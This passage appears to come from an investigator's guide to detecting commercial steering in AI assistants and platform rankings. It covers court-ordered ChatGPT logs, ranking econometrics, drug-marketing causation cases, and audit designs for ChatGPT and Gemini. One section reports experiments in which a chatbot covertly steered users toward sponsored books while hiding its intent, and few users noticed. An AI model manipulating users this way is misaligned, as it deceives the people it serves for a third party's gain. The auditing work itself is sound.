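In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these logs predate a filter that OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. An investigator has the same reason to ask for logs from before a company changed its system, since later logs may make the company's past conduct look better than it was.

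The news outlets suing OpenAI asked for sanctions in July. They accused the company of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its logs and training data for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They relied partly on an OpenAI employee's deposition, which they said contradicted the company's earlier claims (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Anyone requesting a company's logs should therefore also request testimony about which search tools its staff use.

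Both sides now cite the logs. OpenAI says its expert found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million conversations (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). That is about one in 830,000. In the 8.2 million Copilot conversations that Microsoft produced, the publishers' expert found 59,545, about one in 140, that shared at least 16 words with news content (Abu-Fadel, *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, 2026).

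These rates are not comparable, because the Copilot sample contained only conversations that mentioned the publishers' websites, and because sharing 16 words with an article is a much looser test than reproducing it verbatim. Microsoft argues that finding so few matches in a sample chosen to contain them helps its case. An investigator can avoid some of this dispute by getting both sides to agree on the sample and the definition of a match before anyone counts the matches. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled on the main copyright question by 2 November 2026.

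A sample like OpenAI's would not be enough to test for steering. Conversations show what the assistant recommended but not which options it rejected or what each would have earned the company. Removing personal details can also remove evidence, such as the city a user wanted to visit, or the link between a recommendation on Monday and the same user's complaint on Friday. To preserve that link, the company can replace each user's name with a random code and keep the same code across sessions.

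### Comparing rank with product traits

Reimers and Waldfogel, two economists, compare two ways of looking for favouritism in a ranked list. Both start from an equation for how a platform ranks products:

I = κ₁ ln(p) + κ₂δ + ψF + ε

The platform calculates I for each product and shows the highest first. The price is p, and δ is the product's appeal to users before its position affects it. F is 1 for a favoured product and 0 for any other, and ε covers everything else. The weights κ₁ and κ₂ describe how the platform balances sellers' revenue against users' interests. If κ₁ is zero, users get the ranking that suits them best. If the two weights are equal, the ranking comes very close to maximising sellers' total revenue. Reimers and Waldfogel accept any balance between these extremes and treat the ranking as biased if ψ is not zero.

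Their definition of bias therefore leaves out some commercial steering. If the travel company took 10% from every hotel, it would earn more from expensive ones and might give price a large weight. Its users would be worse off, but ψ would be zero because no hotel would have favoured status.

The first method is a regression of rank on product traits:

rank = λX + αp + ψF + ν

X stands for recorded traits such as star rating, reviews and distance from the station, and ν for whatever the equation doesn't account for. The regression estimates how much each trait usually moves a hotel up or down the list. The coefficient ψ is the average difference in rank between favoured hotels and others with the same traits and price. Since the top hotel has rank 1, a ψ of −3 means that favoured hotels appear, on average, three places higher than comparable hotels.

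Unrecorded differences in quality can make this comparison misleading. If the hotels that pay 20% also have quieter rooms, and the log has no field for noise, the regression attributes the effect of the quieter rooms to the hotels' favoured status.

Reimers and Waldfogel simulated lists of 50 products to see how well a regression can detect platform bias. In one version, the platform was strongly biased towards its own products, which had no hidden advantage. In another, the platform was unbiased, but its products tended to have an appeal that the researcher could not observe. The platform's products had an average rank of 14 in both versions. Across all the simulations without bias, the regression correctly found no bias only 13% of the time.

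A company's expert can also hide real favouritism by controlling for the wrong variables. In their slides *The Efficiency Effects of Platform Ranking Regulation* (2025), Reimers and Waldfogel add a term for commission to the ranking equation. They warn that self-preferencing is hard to find in an analysis that also controls for how much each product earns the platform. If the travel company's expert controlled for commission, favoured status would almost by definition make no further difference, because the commission is what makes a hotel favoured. The relevant coefficient would be the one on commission.

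### Comparing sales at the same rank

Alternatively, investigators can compare how well favoured and other items sell from the same position. Without steering, hotels ranked third, for example, should be about equally likely to be booked. If favoured hotels ranked third are booked less often than others in that position, the platform has probably ranked them higher than their likely bookings justified.

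This follows from the ranking equation. Leaving out ε and solving for appeal gives

δ = (I − κ₁ ln(p) − ψF) / κ₂

Two products in the same position have about the same I. If they also have the same price, any difference in appeal must come from ψF, so a positive ψ means the favoured product is less appealing by ψ/κ₂. Nobody can observe appeal directly, but more appealing products sell more than others in the same position. The investigator therefore regresses the logarithm of sales on a separate term for each position, the logarithm of price, and F. A negative coefficient on F is evidence of favouritism.

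Hidden quality distorts this comparison much less, because guests who like quiet rooms book them even if the log has no field for noise. The comparison gave the correct answer in 98% of the simulations, versus 78% for the trait regression, and it never found significant bias in the wrong direction.

But those simulations assumed that a better position raises every product's sales by the same proportion. In *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, Greminger finds that cheaper and more appealing products gain more demand from a higher rank. If favoured hotels are expensive, they may sell less than other hotels in third place even when the ranking is fair. Adjusting for price removes only part of this problem, because the effect of position can depend on price.

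The same-rank comparison also needs sales figures, which outsiders can rarely get. *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (Waldfogel, 2025) lists the data needed to run the tests and measure the harm: search ranks, product characteristics, a marker for the platform's own products, quantities sold, and a way to measure how rank affects sales. An investigator with subpoena-level access could request all of these, including data from any experiments in which the company shuffled its rankings.

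Reimers and Waldfogel had to use less complete data when they tried both methods on three platforms.

| Platform and group | Rank, given the recorded traits | Sales or use at the same rank |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kindle Daily Deals, 2022: books Amazon publishes | 24% better | 50% lower |
| Expedia, 2013: chain hotels | About 0.6 places worse | 0.8 percentage points more likely to be booked |
| Spotify's New Music Friday, 2017: major-label songs | 1.2 places better | Over 40% more streams |

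Both methods found evidence of favouritism on Amazon, but their estimates of its size differed widely. On a list of about 50 books, the trait regression estimated a bias of 5.2 places and the same-rank comparison estimated 42.9. The larger figure would mean that nearly all of Amazon's own titles belonged at the bottom. Reimers and Waldfogel had to infer sales from Amazon's public sales rankings, which may not properly separate purchases from subscription borrowing, and nearly all of Amazon's own titles were available by subscription. Amazon's internal records could show whether the rankings separate the two properly.

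They also estimated that, compared with an unbiased ranking, the bias reduced the benefit to Kindle users by 3.3% and total revenue by 5.3%. They present these figures mainly as an illustration, but the method is valuable because it turns a difference in rank into an estimate of harm.

Expedia does not own hotels, so the researchers looked for bias for or against chains. Both methods suggested a small bias against them. The data were unusually good for this purpose because Expedia had shuffled the results of 121,545 searches, so the researchers could separate the effect of position from the quality of the hotels that normally rank first.

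The major record labels owned stakes in Spotify, which gave it a possible reason to favour their songs. The trait regression suggests that it did, but the same-rank comparison suggests that it ranked them too low. One explanation for the conflict is that major-label songs had appeal that the recorded traits, such as tempo and the artist's past streams, did not capture. Spotify may have known this and ranked the songs higher as a result, but still lower than their popularity justified.

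The streaming data were also incomplete, because only about 36% of the listings reached a country's top 200. The researchers gave every other song the lowest streaming figure they observed. An investigator who ran only the trait regression might have accused Spotify of favouring the major labels, so a steering case should not depend on that method alone when sales data are available.

### When 400 bookings should have been 600

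Suppose the travel assistant's log contains 10,000 searches in which it named a favoured hotel first and 10,000 in which it named another hotel first. Users booked the favoured hotels 400 times and the others 600 times. The standard test for a difference between two proportions starts from the combined booking rate, which is 1,000 out of 20,000, or 5%:

standard error = √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 0.0031

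z = (0.06 − 0.04) / 0.0031 ≈ 6.5

If the two kinds of hotel had the same booking rate, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in ten billion samples.

That calculation treats every search as independent, but the same hotels appear many times. Suppose each group has 50 hotels, each hotel appears 200 times, and the hotels' underlying booking rates typically vary by about two percentage points. Then z falls to about 4, because a few unpopular hotels can lower a whole group's booking rate. This is weaker evidence, but chance is still a poor explanation.

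The company could reply that the averages differ for reasons other than bias. For example, 3% of users in small towns and 7% in cities might book whatever hotel the assistant names first, favoured or not. If the favoured hotels were named first 7,500 times in towns and 2,500 times in cities, they would get 225 + 175 = 400 bookings. If the others were named first 2,500 times in towns and 7,500 times in cities, they would get 75 + 525 = 600, even though the assistant treated every hotel alike.

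Comparing hotels in the same town on similar dates would expose that explanation if it were true. But an honest assistant can still produce a gap in this comparison. Suppose 4% of users would book hotel B on any night if the assistant named it first. For hotel A, the rate is 6% on nights when it offers a discount and 3% on other nights. An honest assistant names A first on the discount nights and B first on the rest. The log again shows 6% for A and 4% for B, although the assistant picked the better hotel every time.

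Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) studied it in police searches, where officers can apply the same standard of suspicion to two groups and still find contraband at different rates. Average outcomes reflect many easy decisions, but a company's preferences matter most in close ones.

The investigator can use the scores in the log to select searches in which the company's own model predicted almost the same booking rate for A and B, then check which hotel the assistant named. If the assistant named B in 90% of these near-ties, the discount nights can't explain that. The scores should also meet Haupt's calibration condition. Among hotels with a predicted rate of 5%, about 5% of users should book, whether or not the hotel is favoured.

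Steering can also occur without leaving a gap, because warm enough descriptions could raise the favoured hotels' bookings from 400 to 600. A chatbot has more room to do this than a search engine that shows every hotel in the same format. The investigator therefore needs the wording of each recommendation and shouldn't treat equal sales as proof that a chatbot is neutral.

If the gap remains after these checks, it is good evidence that the assistant ranks favoured hotels higher than their appeal to users warrants. It does not establish whether commission is the reason or how much users lost. That loss depends on what they would otherwise have booked and paid.

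### Using dated changes to find the cause

The dates of commission changes can help isolate the effect of commission on recommendations. Suppose the assistant named hotel B first in 40% of eligible searches before the hotel's commission rose from 10% to 20%, and in 55% afterwards. Over the same weeks, the share for similar hotels whose commission stayed at 10% rose from 40% to 43%. B's share rose by 15 percentage points and theirs by 3, so the estimated effect of the increase is 12 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

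The estimate is reliable only if B would otherwise have followed the same trend as the comparison hotels. A hotel might raise its commission in the month it reopens after a renovation, and the renovation could justify recommending it more. A commission change that the travel company imposed on a whole region is better evidence because it didn't depend on any one hotel's circumstances. Unplanned events, such as Amazon running out of a product, can be similarly useful. If the company can still run the old system, replaying logged searches with only the commission changed is a more direct test.

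A change in the law can also provide the date. In 2024 Waldfogel found that Amazon's own brands fell about ten places in its search results after the EU designated the company a gatekeeper in September 2023. Reimers and Waldfogel note that the prices of those products had not changed relative to others. Shoppers had no obvious reason to suddenly like them less, so Amazon had probably changed how it ranked them.

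Medical researchers have used the same approach to study detailing, in which drug companies' sales representatives visit doctors to promote products. Simply comparing doctors who receive visits with those who don't is misleading because companies send representatives to doctors who already prescribe a lot. When a hospital restricts visits, its doctors' exposure changes for a reason that has little to do with any one doctor's prescribing.

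Larkin and colleagues (JAMA, 2017) studied 19 US academic medical centres that introduced such restrictions between 2006 and 2012. They compared 2,126 doctors at these centres with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere, using more than 16 million prescriptions. After the restrictions, the average market share of a promoted drug fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group, from a baseline of 19.3%. The share of drugs that companies did not promote this way rose by 0.84 points.

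Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven centres that limited gifts, restricted representatives' access and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight centres with weaker policies. This makes it more plausible that the restrictions caused the change. However, the centres chose when to act, and those with strict rules may have been discouraging the use of expensive drugs in other ways at the same time.

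A smaller study by King and colleagues (2013), in the BMJ, looked at doctors from 14 medical schools that restricted gifts from drug companies. Those who had trained under the restrictions were less likely to prescribe two of three newly marketed psychiatric drugs, but there was no significant difference for the third.

### Statistical proof in Kaiser v. Pfizer

Kaiser, a large Californian health insurer and hospital group, sued Pfizer to recover what it had paid for gabapentin prescribed for unapproved uses. Unlike the prosecutors in the Practice Fusion case, Kaiser had to prove that the marketing caused doctors to write the prescriptions.

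Kaiser relied on an analysis by Meredith Rosenthal, a health economist at Harvard. Rosenthal used national data to estimate how prescriptions for each condition had responded to Pfizer's promotional spending over time. She then calculated how many prescriptions doctors would have written without Pfizer's promotion for that condition, and attributed the difference to the marketing. By this method, Pfizer's marketing accounted for more than 99% of psychiatrists' gabapentin prescriptions for bipolar disorder, but only about 28% of neurologists' prescriptions for migraine.

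Pfizer objected that national totals can't show why a particular doctor prescribed a drug. Doctors also rely on colleagues, journals and their experience with earlier patients, so Pfizer argued that Kaiser had to identify the doctors whom the marketing had misled. In 2010 a jury awarded Kaiser $47 million, tripled to $142 million under federal racketeering law.

The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the verdict in April 2013. It accepted regression as a well-established way to prove causation and noted that courts rely on it in employment discrimination cases. The same day, it revived lawsuits in which other payers, including the insurer Aetna, relied on the same analysis.

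Besides the statistics, the jury in Kaiser's case heard that Pfizer had suppressed unfavourable trial results and given misleading information directly to the Kaiser staff who advised its doctors about drugs. This evidence matters because Rosenthal's type of analysis is less reliable if a company spends more on promotion when it sees that a new use is already catching on, since rising sales then cause the spending as well as the reverse. The estimate also measures the effect of promotion in general, so Kaiser needed other evidence that the promotion was fraudulent.

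Other appeals courts have been less receptive. In 2010 the Second Circuit rejected a class action over the antipsychotic Zyprexa, holding that general proof could not establish causation when each doctor made an individual decision. In 2017 the Seventh Circuit dismissed a suit over the epilepsy drug Depakote because too many steps separated the marketing from the insurers' losses. An investigator who plans to rely on aggregate statistics in the United States should check early which court would hear the case.

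Pfizer's objection is weaker when the decision-maker is a recommendation model. Doctors differ in training, habits and patients, but one version of a model applies the same learned rules to every search. If its recommendations shift towards hotel B across 10,000 searches after a commission change, the company can't attribute the shift to 10,000 independent judgements. The company could still make that argument about the users, who each decide whether to follow the advice. A claim for money they lost would therefore require more proof than a claim that the company misled them about how it chose its recommendations.

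## Auditing the live product from outside

An investigator usually has to give a court or an agency some reason for suspicion before getting a company's logs. A black-box audit can provide that reason. The auditor tests the live product using only what users can type in and see, so the audit doesn't depend on the company's help. Once the logs arrive, the investigator can also check them against the audit results. If the travel assistant recommended hotel B in 55% of an auditor's searches but in only 40% of similar searches in the logs, the company would have to explain the gap.

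### Why complaints are a poor alarm

Investigators can't rely on user complaints to reveal this kind of steering, because most users don't notice it. In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book with a chatbot, compared with 22.4% with a search page. Only 22.3% of those the chatbot had tried to persuade said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 14.6% noticed bias, and 40.7% still chose a sponsored book.

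Warnings made little difference. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and labeled those books "Sponsored". Of these people, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels, a difference small enough to be chance. People who used a chatbot were also more satisfied than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was steering them. Similarly, participants in the user study *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) did not prefer ad-free answers to answers with ads written into them.

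Suppose 10,000 people use a shopping chatbot that steers as effectively as the one in the main experiment, and 1% of those who notice any bias complain. The company would receive about 22 complaints, even though the chatbot had steered roughly 3,900 people to a sponsored product. A lack of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that a system is neutral, but any complaints that do arrive can suggest which queries to test.

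### The procedure

A September 2026 audit of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the AI summaries above some search results) is a good example to follow. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 shopping questions to five versions of these products, three times each. Three were the consumer versions, and the other two were the application programming interfaces (APIs) of ChatGPT and Gemini, which developers use to send prompts from their own software. The researchers did not test whether payments affected the answers, but an investigator with a list of favoured items could use the same method to do so.

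The queries should come from real users, because an investigator who writes them could unintentionally choose the ones that make the company look worst. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found 2,528 requests for commercial advice in two public collections of chatbot conversations and selected 117 that asked for a physical product in fairly general terms. Half were no more than eight words long, and the researchers kept the original spelling. People in those collections are unusually interested in technology, so the queries don't represent all shoppers. An investigator who has the travel assistant's logs can draw a better sample from them.

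An audit should use the same accounts and location throughout, since an assistant may answer a user in Amsterdam differently from one in Chicago. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues stayed logged out, opened a new browser profile for each chatbot query, and connected through home internet addresses in the Netherlands. This removes most personalisation, but the results may not hold for users whose past chats the assistant remembers. An audit of ads also needs accounts on the tiers that show them.

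It helps to run two identical accounts, because any differences between their results are noise. The investigator can subtract that noise from the differences between, say, a rich user's results and a poor user's. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study that used this method and found personalisation in 11.7% of Google's results. The investigator should also check the results against ordinary users' records, because a system may treat auditors differently from other people. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) describes how volunteers can supply these records through a browser extension.

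The investigator should run each query several times, preferably some hours apart and with the queries in a new order each time, so that a brief fault or a change in the news doesn't affect every run. For each run, the investigator should save a screenshot, the full page and the data sent to the browser, which can include links and product details that the page doesn't display. The record should also include any ads, each product's price and the order in which the products appeared.

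The auditor then has to turn the answers into data, for example by noting which hotel the assistant named first and whether it called that hotel the best. Two or three people should label the same sample independently, without knowing which hotels pay more. A language model can label the rest if its labels agree with theirs. Without this check, an auditor could publish results based on labels that are little better than chance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Their model scored 0.88 at listing the recommended products but only 0.08 at recognising an unranked list, and they left the second measure out of their analysis.

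The last step is to compare the answers with a baseline, such as recommending the cheaper of two otherwise equal hotels. Counting how often a sponsor's name appears is not enough, because the assistant might have named it anyway. Qiu and Mei argue that auditors should compare the quality of a sponsored answer with that of an answer produced without the commercial influence. An outsider can rarely obtain that second answer, so the Amazon studies described below look for situations that approximate it.

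### How many queries an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant recommends a hotel chain more often to one group of users than to another. If the true rates are 20% and 25%, the number of queries needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,100

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of queries needed, so detecting a rise from 20% to 22.5% takes about 4,200 per group.

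These have to be independent queries. An assistant that recommends the chain once in reply to a question is more likely to do so when someone repeats the question, so three answers to one question contain less information than single answers to three questions. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of repeats and ρ, normally between 0 and 1, measures how similar the repeats are. With 117 questions, three repeats and a ρ of 0.5, the 351 answers count as only about 176. Two groups of that size could reliably detect a rise from 20% to about 33%, but would probably miss one to 25%.

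Sending the same questions to both groups can reduce the number needed. If the result differs between the groups for only 15% of questions, about 470 questions are enough to detect the five-point rise. The reduction disappears if the assistant's answers to the same question vary almost as much as its answers to different questions.

Collecting this much data is feasible but slow. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid being blocked. At that rate, two groups of 1,100 queries take nearly two days. Harpenau and colleagues warn that automated collection may also break a website's terms of service, and that the legal position of researchers who do it is uncertain. An agency or litigant should get legal advice before starting, since the company will probably raise the issue.

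### Unstable answers

ChatGPT often gives a confident recommendation, then a different one when asked the same question again. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT used first-person expressions of preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

To measure how much the recommendations changed, the researchers divided the number of products that two answers shared by the total number of distinct products in the two answers. If one answer names hotels A, B and C and the next names C, D and E, the overlap is one out of five, or 20%. Answers to the same question overlapped by an average of 17.8% for ChatGPT, 28.7% for Gemini and 42.1% for Google's AI Overviews. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed about as much as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overview did. The true overlaps are somewhat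 higher, because they counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

A single screenshot of the travel assistant recommending hotel A or hotel B is therefore almost useless as evidence of whether the company is steering. A company could steer by raising B's chance of being recommended from 20% to 30%, and this would show up only in the share of answers recommending B over many queries.

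### Why API results can't stand in for the product

Auditors like APIs because they are fast and let them choose the model and its settings, but an API usually provides only part of what a consumer uses. ChatGPT's website adds a hidden system prompt, its own search setup, product displays and, for some users, ads. Commercial steering could come from any of these. If a travel company rents its model from a developer and writes "prefer partner hotels" in the system prompt, an auditor who queries the developer's API will be testing the model without that instruction.

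Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared each product's website with its API by sending each question to the website and then, within a fraction of a second of capturing the answer, to the API. The sources shown by the website and the API, counted by web domain, overlapped on average by only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Variation from one answer to the next explains only part of this difference, because two website answers to the same question overlapped by 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini.

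ChatGPT's API also cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often than the website did, and technology publications such as TechRadar less often. An auditor who used only the API might have accused ChatGPT of relying too heavily on companies' descriptions of their own products, when consumers were mostly seeing links to reviews.

This comparison has two limits. It covered the sources but not the recommended products, which might overlap more. The researchers may also have compared two different models, because ChatGPT's website did not show which model was answering logged-out users.

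Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate through their APIs than on their websites, even on tests unrelated to shopping. They submitted each question to both within seconds, using the closest matching models they could identify and turning off search and other tools where they could. They then tried to make the APIs behave like the websites by adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the settings, but this did not reliably close the gap. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and an outside auditor would have the same problem.

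API results are still useful for some questions. If a model favours a brand through the API with no system prompt, the model itself probably learned that preference, and the investigator should look at its training. APIs can also show more about how a system reached an answer. In the September audit, OpenAI's API returned an average of 37 web pages per search, and the answer cited about three of them. An auditor could use the longer list to check whether the search found a cheaper hotel that the answer left out. But a claim about what consumers saw needs evidence from the product they use.

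### What outside audits of Amazon found

Several teams have audited Amazon from outside and reached different conclusions about whether it favours the products it sells itself, partly because they looked at different parts of the site.

In *When the Umpire is also a Player*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) collected recommendations from the pages of 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries on Amazon's Indian site. They compared two lists on these pages, one of sponsored products and one of products that other customers had viewed. At least 94% of Amazon's own-brand products appeared somewhere in the sponsored lists, while more than half of other companies' products never did. On several measures, the sponsored lists favoured Amazon's brands much more than the unsponsored lists did.

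This is good evidence that Amazon's brands got more exposure, but weak evidence that they were treated unfairly. A seller who never buys an ad can't appear in a sponsored list, and Amazon had not said whether its own brands paid for their places. Dash and colleagues also assumed that the unsponsored list was an unbiased baseline. As they point out, ads bring a product more views, and those views later influence the unsponsored recommendations. If that had already happened, the baseline favoured Amazon too, and the comparison understated the bias.

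Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, found almost no favouritism in Amazon's unsponsored search results in Germany, France and the UK. They measured each product's visibility across a very large number of searches. In their first study, they followed products offered by both Amazon and outside sellers, and compared each product's visibility when Amazon was the default seller and when someone else was. Only one of eight samples, best-selling products in France, showed a significant advantage for Amazon (4.9%). If the eight tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time.

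Their second study found that Amazon Basics products were 46% to 50% less visible than close substitutes from other brands. This makes strong favouritism in those search results unlikely, but the finding depends on adjustments for factors including sales rank and Prime delivery. If Amazon had already increased a product's sales by favouring it, adjusting for sales would hide some of that favouritism. The researchers also used anonymous browsing sessions, so they could not test whether Amazon favours itself in personalised results.

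Other parts of the site look worse for Amazon. In *Steering in One Click*, Raval studied the Buy Box, which determines whose offer a shopper gets by default. An outside seller with perfect ratings that used Amazon's warehouses was as disadvantaged as if it had charged 16% more than Amazon. For an equally good seller that shipped its own goods, the equivalent was 46%. *What's in the Box?* compares the US and Canadian versions of a box on Amazon's site that suggests similar items. The US version often suggested alternatives to Amazon Basics products, while the Canadian version systematically left those alternatives out. Rival products that were suggested in the US but not in Canada lost 11% of their sales.

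These studies conflict less than they seem to, because a company can rank its search results fairly and still favour itself in a box further down the page. An auditor should list every place where the product makes a recommendation and test each one, or at least avoid clearing the whole site after testing only one.

### What happened when Amazon ran out of stock

Chen and Tsai (2024), in *Steering via algorithmic recommendations*, came closest to showing that Amazon's own interest causally affects its recommendations. They studied the "Frequently Bought Together" box, which appears on a product's page and suggests one or two others to add to the order. Amazon and outside sellers often offer the same product on one page, so shoppers can still buy it there when Amazon runs out. Chen and Tsai found that when Amazon ran out, the product's chance of being suggested on another product's page fell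 by eight percentage points.

In an ordinary comparison, the products that Amazon sells may be better than the rest in ways that nobody recorded. Here the product, its description and its reviews are the same before and after Amazon stops selling it directly. A shopper who buys a torch needs batteries as much on Tuesday as on Monday. The main change is Amazon's income from the sale, which drops from the full retail price to a commission of around 15%.

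In an example from Chen and Tsai's 2021 working paper, shoppers are four times as likely to want a product that only outside sellers offer as one that Amazon also sells. Amazon still earns more by recommending the second product, because it can expect to keep about 70% of the margin on it, compared with 15% on the first.

A stockout might also lead the remaining sellers to charge more, or unusual demand might have caused the stockout in the first place. To check for this, the working paper says, Chen and Tsai recorded the suggestions for 6.7 million products five times between December 2019 and February 2020, along with daily prices and sales ranks. Prices and sales were fairly steady before Amazon ran out. A 20% change in price or popularity altered the chance of a suggestion by only about 0.3 points, far too little to explain a drop of eight points.

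They also tested two cases where the effect should not appear. When Amazon ran out of the product whose page contained the box, the suggestions in the box hardly changed (0.1 points). When outside sellers joined or left a product's page, that product's chance of being suggested did not change significantly. So the box responded to the absence of Amazon's own offer on a suggested product, not to supply disruptions in general.

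Chen and Tsai found evidence against the remaining alternative explanation, that shoppers prefer to buy from Amazon, perhaps because they trust its delivery. Amazon's products did better even than those that outside sellers shipped from Amazon's warehouses, which makes delivery a less likely explanation. Suggestions that pointed to Amazon's products also generated fewer additional sales than the others, when one would expect more if shoppers preferred them.

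The study therefore has evidence for departure, direction and cause, but not for knowledge, the fourth claim in an accusation of steering. It also does not cover brands that only Amazon sells, such as Amazon Basics, because nobody can buy those when Amazon runs out of stock.

For the travel assistant, the equivalent of a stockout would be a fall in a hotel's commission. Anyone can see on Amazon's website when Amazon runs out of a product, but outsiders usually can't see commission changes, so an auditor would need to get the date of the next one from the contracts.

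### Testing whether ads affect answers

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Outsiders can check whether ads look separate from answers more easily than whether they influence them. A study of 91 simulated accounts found that ads were "clearly separated" from the text of the response, according to Communicate. But we can infer little from that visual separation about whether an advertiser's payment affects the answer.

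Marketing firms have counted how often advertisers appear in ChatGPT's answers. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* covers 50,006 queries, of which 12,974 produced an ad. In 96.37% of placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. Floodlight, an advertising firm, reported a similar result in Star-Telegram's *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising*, but only about 88 of its 550 queries produced ads.

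These counts make it unlikely that advertising routinely gets companies into answers. They can't rule out a smaller effect, because neither firm reports how often the same companies would have appeared without advertising. In SE Ranking's data, answers cited the advertiser in 3.63% of placements. If the rate without advertising was 2%, advertising might have nearly doubled it, but if that rate was 5%, advertising didn't help. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that SE Ranking found 14% of ads to be a poor fit for the subject of the chat, so those ads could hardly have matched the answer anyway.

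A better test again uses difference-in-differences, comparing users who see ads with users who don't, before and after a campaign begins. ChatGPT's paid Plus and Pro plans have no ads, so their users can be the comparison group for users on the Free and Go tiers. Suppose a hotel chain starts advertising on 1 March, and an auditor sends the same kinds of hotel queries from both groups in February and March. The table shows how often ChatGPT recommends the chain.

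| Tier | February | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, with ads | 20% | 27% | +7 points |
| Plus, without ads | 22% | 24% | +2 points |

The estimated effect of the campaign is five points. Comparing against the Plus tier accounts for the chain's other marketing, which could affect answers on both tiers through web search.

This design needs more data than a simple comparison because each of the four percentages has its own sampling error. Detecting a five-point effect takes about 2,200 independent queries in each cell, or nearly 9,000 in total. The auditor also has to start before the campaign does, since nobody can query February's version of ChatGPT later. To measure the effect of introducing ads at all, an auditor in the US had to start before 9 February 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that some users on the Free and Go tiers would see them. An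 investigator who wants ChatGPT's earlier answers now has to get them from OpenAI's logs.

No published study appears to have compared paid and ad-supported tiers in this way. The closest is the marketing agency Seer Interactive's before-and-after analysis of 206,412 responses, *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*. It reports that citations per response rose from 5.7 to 10.4 at the start of December 2025, and concludes that OpenAI was preparing for advertising. But OpenAI changes ChatGPT often, and without a comparison group the agency could not tell whether the rise came from preparations for advertising or from an ordinary update to ChatGPT's search.

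Comparing tiers doesn't fully solve this problem, because paying users may get different models, and an update may reach one tier first. An auditor can check for these effects by tracking rival hotel chains that didn't advertise. If the campaign caused the change, the advertiser should gain on the Free tier but its rivals should not. An update would probably affect several chains at once, with some gaining and others losing.

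OpenAI's settings allow a cleaner comparison, because users on the Free tier can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day. An auditor could create a set of new Free accounts, turn off ads on a random half, and send the same queries from all of them. The two halves should then differ only in whether they see ads, though the auditor would need to confirm with OpenAI that both get the same model. If OpenAI let advertisers influence the answers for everyone, including people who never see an ad, the two halves would give the same result and the test would miss the influence. Comparing the Free and Plus tiers would miss it too.

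To cover that possibility, the auditor can control when the campaign runs. OpenAI sells ads through a self-service system, so a cooperating hotel chain could toss a coin each week to decide whether to advertise. If ChatGPT recommended the chain more often in the advertising weeks, on any tier, the season and the chain's other plans would be unlikely explanations. The chain would have to keep the rest of its marketing unchanged, and the test would have to run for enough weeks that chance differences between them average out.

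If any of these tests finds no effect, the auditor should report how large an effect it could have missed. With 2,200 queries in each cell of the table, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. An estimate of zero would be compatible with a campaign that raised the chain's share of recommendations from 20% to 23%. An increase of that size could be worth a lot of money to a company with more than a billion users.

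## Querying the model with one thing changed

An auditor who compares ChatGPT's answers from two different months or subscription tiers has to rule out everything else that differed between them. A counterfactual query avoids most of that work by using a pair of queries that are identical except for one factor, such as the commission that hotel B pays a fictional travel company. If the assistant recommends B more often when the commission is 20% than when it is 10%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the commission caused it.

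Because answers vary from one run to the next, the investigator needs many pairs of queries, including some identical pairs to measure how often the answer changes on its own.

### Four changes, from the weakest evidence to the strongest

| Change | What a shift in recommendations would establish | The company's likely reply | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two hotels' names | The model favours a brand | The brand is famous, and nobody paid for the preference | Any user |
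| Swap which hotel the system lists as a partner | Partner status affects recommendations | The model took "partner" as a sign of reliability | Company staff in a supervised session |
| Change the commission field | The amount the company earns affects recommendations | The live assistant never sees that field | Company staff in a supervised session |
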